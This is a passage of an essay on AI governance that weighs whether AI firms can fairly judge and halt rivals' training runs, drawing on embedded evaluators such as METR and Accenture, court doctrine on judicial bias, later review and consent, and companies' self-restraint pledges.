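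OpenAI announced in November 2026 that Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, would assess it from the inside. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. Bak-Coleman does not claim that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and a small investment may not affect a report. But if Goodfire could order OpenAI to stop a training run, OpenAI could fairly object that its closest rival partly owned the judge.

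### The evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic gives its outside evaluators employee-like access without giving up the decision. Amodei wanted them to check that Anthropic followed its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

Anthropic's first evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that Anthropic would pay for the work directly, although the company said pooled or government money would be better. Accenture was also the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, so it had two commercial reasons to stay on good terms with the company it was evaluating.

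METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems, is better placed. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier firms, though it acknowledges using a significant amount of free access to the companies' models. In October Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic can make them remove certain categories of information, such as customer data and model designs, but they may say publicly whether they think a removal was justified.

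The arrangement produced some real disagreement. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assessed the company's August report. It accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

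Readers could not check most of the reasoning behind METR's wider assessment of Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Withholding such information is a sensible precaution, and it also protects Anthropic's lead. An official deciding whether to order a halt would need to see all the evidence.

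None of these evaluators can stop anything. Anthropic wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that the safety of its models "remains our responsibility". Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it, and that METR's staff have closer social ties to the company than an auditor could lawfully have. Better access would not answer the criticism about authority, because METR can only publish, while a bank supervisor works for an agency that can give the bank orders.

 

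Reports still matter because somebody with authority can act on them. If every frontier firm had evaluators like METR's and a public agency received their unredacted findings, no firm would need to judge another. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, expects that giving government the power to block training would cause many problems, but prefers this to trusting companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own work.

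A neutral agency would also lack an agreed method for assessing risk. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Two disinterested officials could therefore study the same project and disagree, though not because of a financial stake in the outcome.

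### Letting a court correct the decision later

A firm might propose to stop the rival first and let a neutral court review the halt afterwards. American courts are wary of this. In *Ward*, the Supreme Court held that the possibility of a new trial did not cure the mayor's bias.

The Court is less strict when the first decision works like an accusation. In *Marshall v. Jerrico* (1980) it upheld a system in which Labor Department officials set fines for illegal child labour and the money helped pay for their agency's enforcement work. An employer who objected got a fresh hearing before an independent judge. The Court regarded the officials as more like prosecutors than judges.

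European human rights law gives later review more weight. In *Albert and Le Compte v Belgium* (1983), a case about doctors disciplined by their professional body, the European Court of Human Rights said that such a body need not meet every requirement of a fair trial if a court that does meet them can later hear the case with full power over the facts and the law. But a year later, in a case where one of the judges in an ordinary criminal court had previously investigated the defendant, the Court held that the trial court itself had to be impartial.

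English judges have disagreed about whether a fair appeal makes up for an unfair first hearing. In 1970 Mr Justice Megarry asked why a union member with a right to a fair trial and a fair appeal should have to accept an unfair trial and a fair appeal. The Privy Council, which hears appeals from some Commonwealth countries, thought this too sweeping in *Calvin v Carr* (1979). Racing stewards in Australia had disqualified a horse's part-owner for a year, and he complained that their inquiry was unfair. The Privy Council held that a full and fair appeal to the Jockey Club's committee was enough, partly because people who join such a sport accept its procedures as a whole.

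All of this assumes that a successful appeal can undo the first decision, which is true of a fine but not of a year of lost training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's November essay, in which he wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A rival that won its appeal after six months might be allowed to continue only after losing its lead. If the firm had destroyed the rival's model instead of pausing its training, a court could award only money, and would have to guess how much the lost lead had been worth.

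A short pause ordered by a neutral judge is a better answer to an emergency. American federal courts can issue a temporary restraining order before hearing the other side. The order normally expires within 14 days, though the judge can extend it once for the same period. Developers save copies of a model during training, so a judge could freeze a run without destroying it. The applicant usually has to put up money to compensate the opponent if the order proves wrongful, which also discourages requests made for profit. If a firm expected to gain 40 from a wrongful pause but had to pay the rival 60, it would lose 20 by asking for one.

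No appeal can reverse a catastrophe either, so the judge may have to act quickly on incomplete evidence.

### Consent after disclosure

English parties can accept a judge who has an interest in their case, provided they know the relevant facts and make their choice clear. A party who wants to object must do so in time. In *Locabail* (2000), the Court of Appeal refused to let a litigant who had learned of a possible conflict wait for the result before complaining. American federal law is stricter about money. Section 455 lets parties waive an objection based only on appearances, once the judge has fully disclosed the problem, but not an objection to the judge's financial interest.

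A rival might consent by contract, with two firms agreeing in advance that each could stop the other's training if certain tests went badly. But full disclosure would be difficult, since each firm would have to reveal what it expected to gain, and a rival that depended on the other's chips or models might sign because it had no choice. The firms would also have to avoid breaking antitrust law. If they trusted each other enough to make such a contract, they could just as easily name a neutral arbitrator.

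Disclosing a conflict of interest does not amount to consent if nobody has a chance to object. According to Bak-Coleman, one of the people who assessed Anthropic for METR was in talks with the company about a job. The answer on the published checklist to the question about staff who worked for Anthropic was still "No", because the question covered only current employment. The disclosure helped readers judge the report, but it came after the assessment was complete.

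The rival's consent would not cover everyone else the arrangement affects. The rival's customers might lose a product they relied on, and the public would bear the risk if the two firms agreed to overlook each other's dangerous projects. Nobody can ask all these people individually, but a legislature could accept an arrangement on their behalf. It could not waive the rival's own right to an impartial judge.

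### Acting against one's own interest

Courts trust people more when they speak against their own interest. American evidence rules normally exclude what an absent person said outside court, but make an exception for a statement so damaging to that person's finances that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. The exception bears on whether to believe the person and gives them no authority to decide the case.

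OpenAI made a promise of this sort in its 2018 charter. It worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without enough time for safety. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

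A firm that kept this promise from OpenAI's charter would stop competing for its rival's customers, so it would be hard to accuse of greed. But OpenAI would decide whether the other project was close enough and safe enough, and it would have a commercial reason to say no. The charter gives nobody outside the company a way to enforce the promise. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI was still competing with Anthropic, which had overtaken it in revenue, so the promise was having no visible effect. Saunders thought the clause was mostly unrealistic.

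Keeping it could also hurt third parties. If OpenAI joined forces with Anthropic, Google would face one much stronger competitor instead of two. By helping Anthropic, OpenAI would have acted against its own interest, but it might then share Anthropic's interest in stopping Google.

Anthropic showed real but modest restraint when it delayed the main training of its next model from November to January, mostly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Lifland, whose group forecasts AI progress, estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because the company's other research continued. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished training one set of models and would have spent the time refining them anyway. Another replied that if such a public statement were a cover for racing ahead,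 someone at the company would probably expose it.

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, not to use each new frontier model for capabilities research in the first 14 days after training it. This briefly gives up the advantage that Howard complained about in June, when Anthropic kept its best model for its own frontier research. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculated that if six more generations of models remained before humans lost control, the waits would gain at most 84 days. Lifland was more impressed, and predicted that keeping to the wait as progress accelerated would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks.

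Amodei would like the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has not adopted one on its own. Häggström considers this indefensible, arguing that a company that may be about to destroy the world should delay whether or not its competitors do. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post defended Anthropic's position as rational for a company that believes it is safer than its rivals, because stopping alone would leave AI development to them. That defence relies on Anthropic comparing itself with its competitors, which is the kind of judgment the *nemo iudex* rule guards against.

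These steps are reasonable evidence that Anthropic believes in the danger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, gives the company similar partial credit, because it sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes does not. But doubt about sincerity was not the main difficulty, and a firm that has stopped its own work may have a stronger interest in stopping its rivals, because it loses ground to them while it waits. In the earlier example, a firm that gained 40 from a rival's halt would order one when the probability of catastrophe was above 0.6%. If its own pause raised that gain to 60, its threshold would fall to 0.4%, further from the impartial figure of 1%.

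Amodei has also written that Anthropic would stop altogether if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Anthropic would be the judge of that too, with about $1.75 trillion of its shareholders' money at stake.
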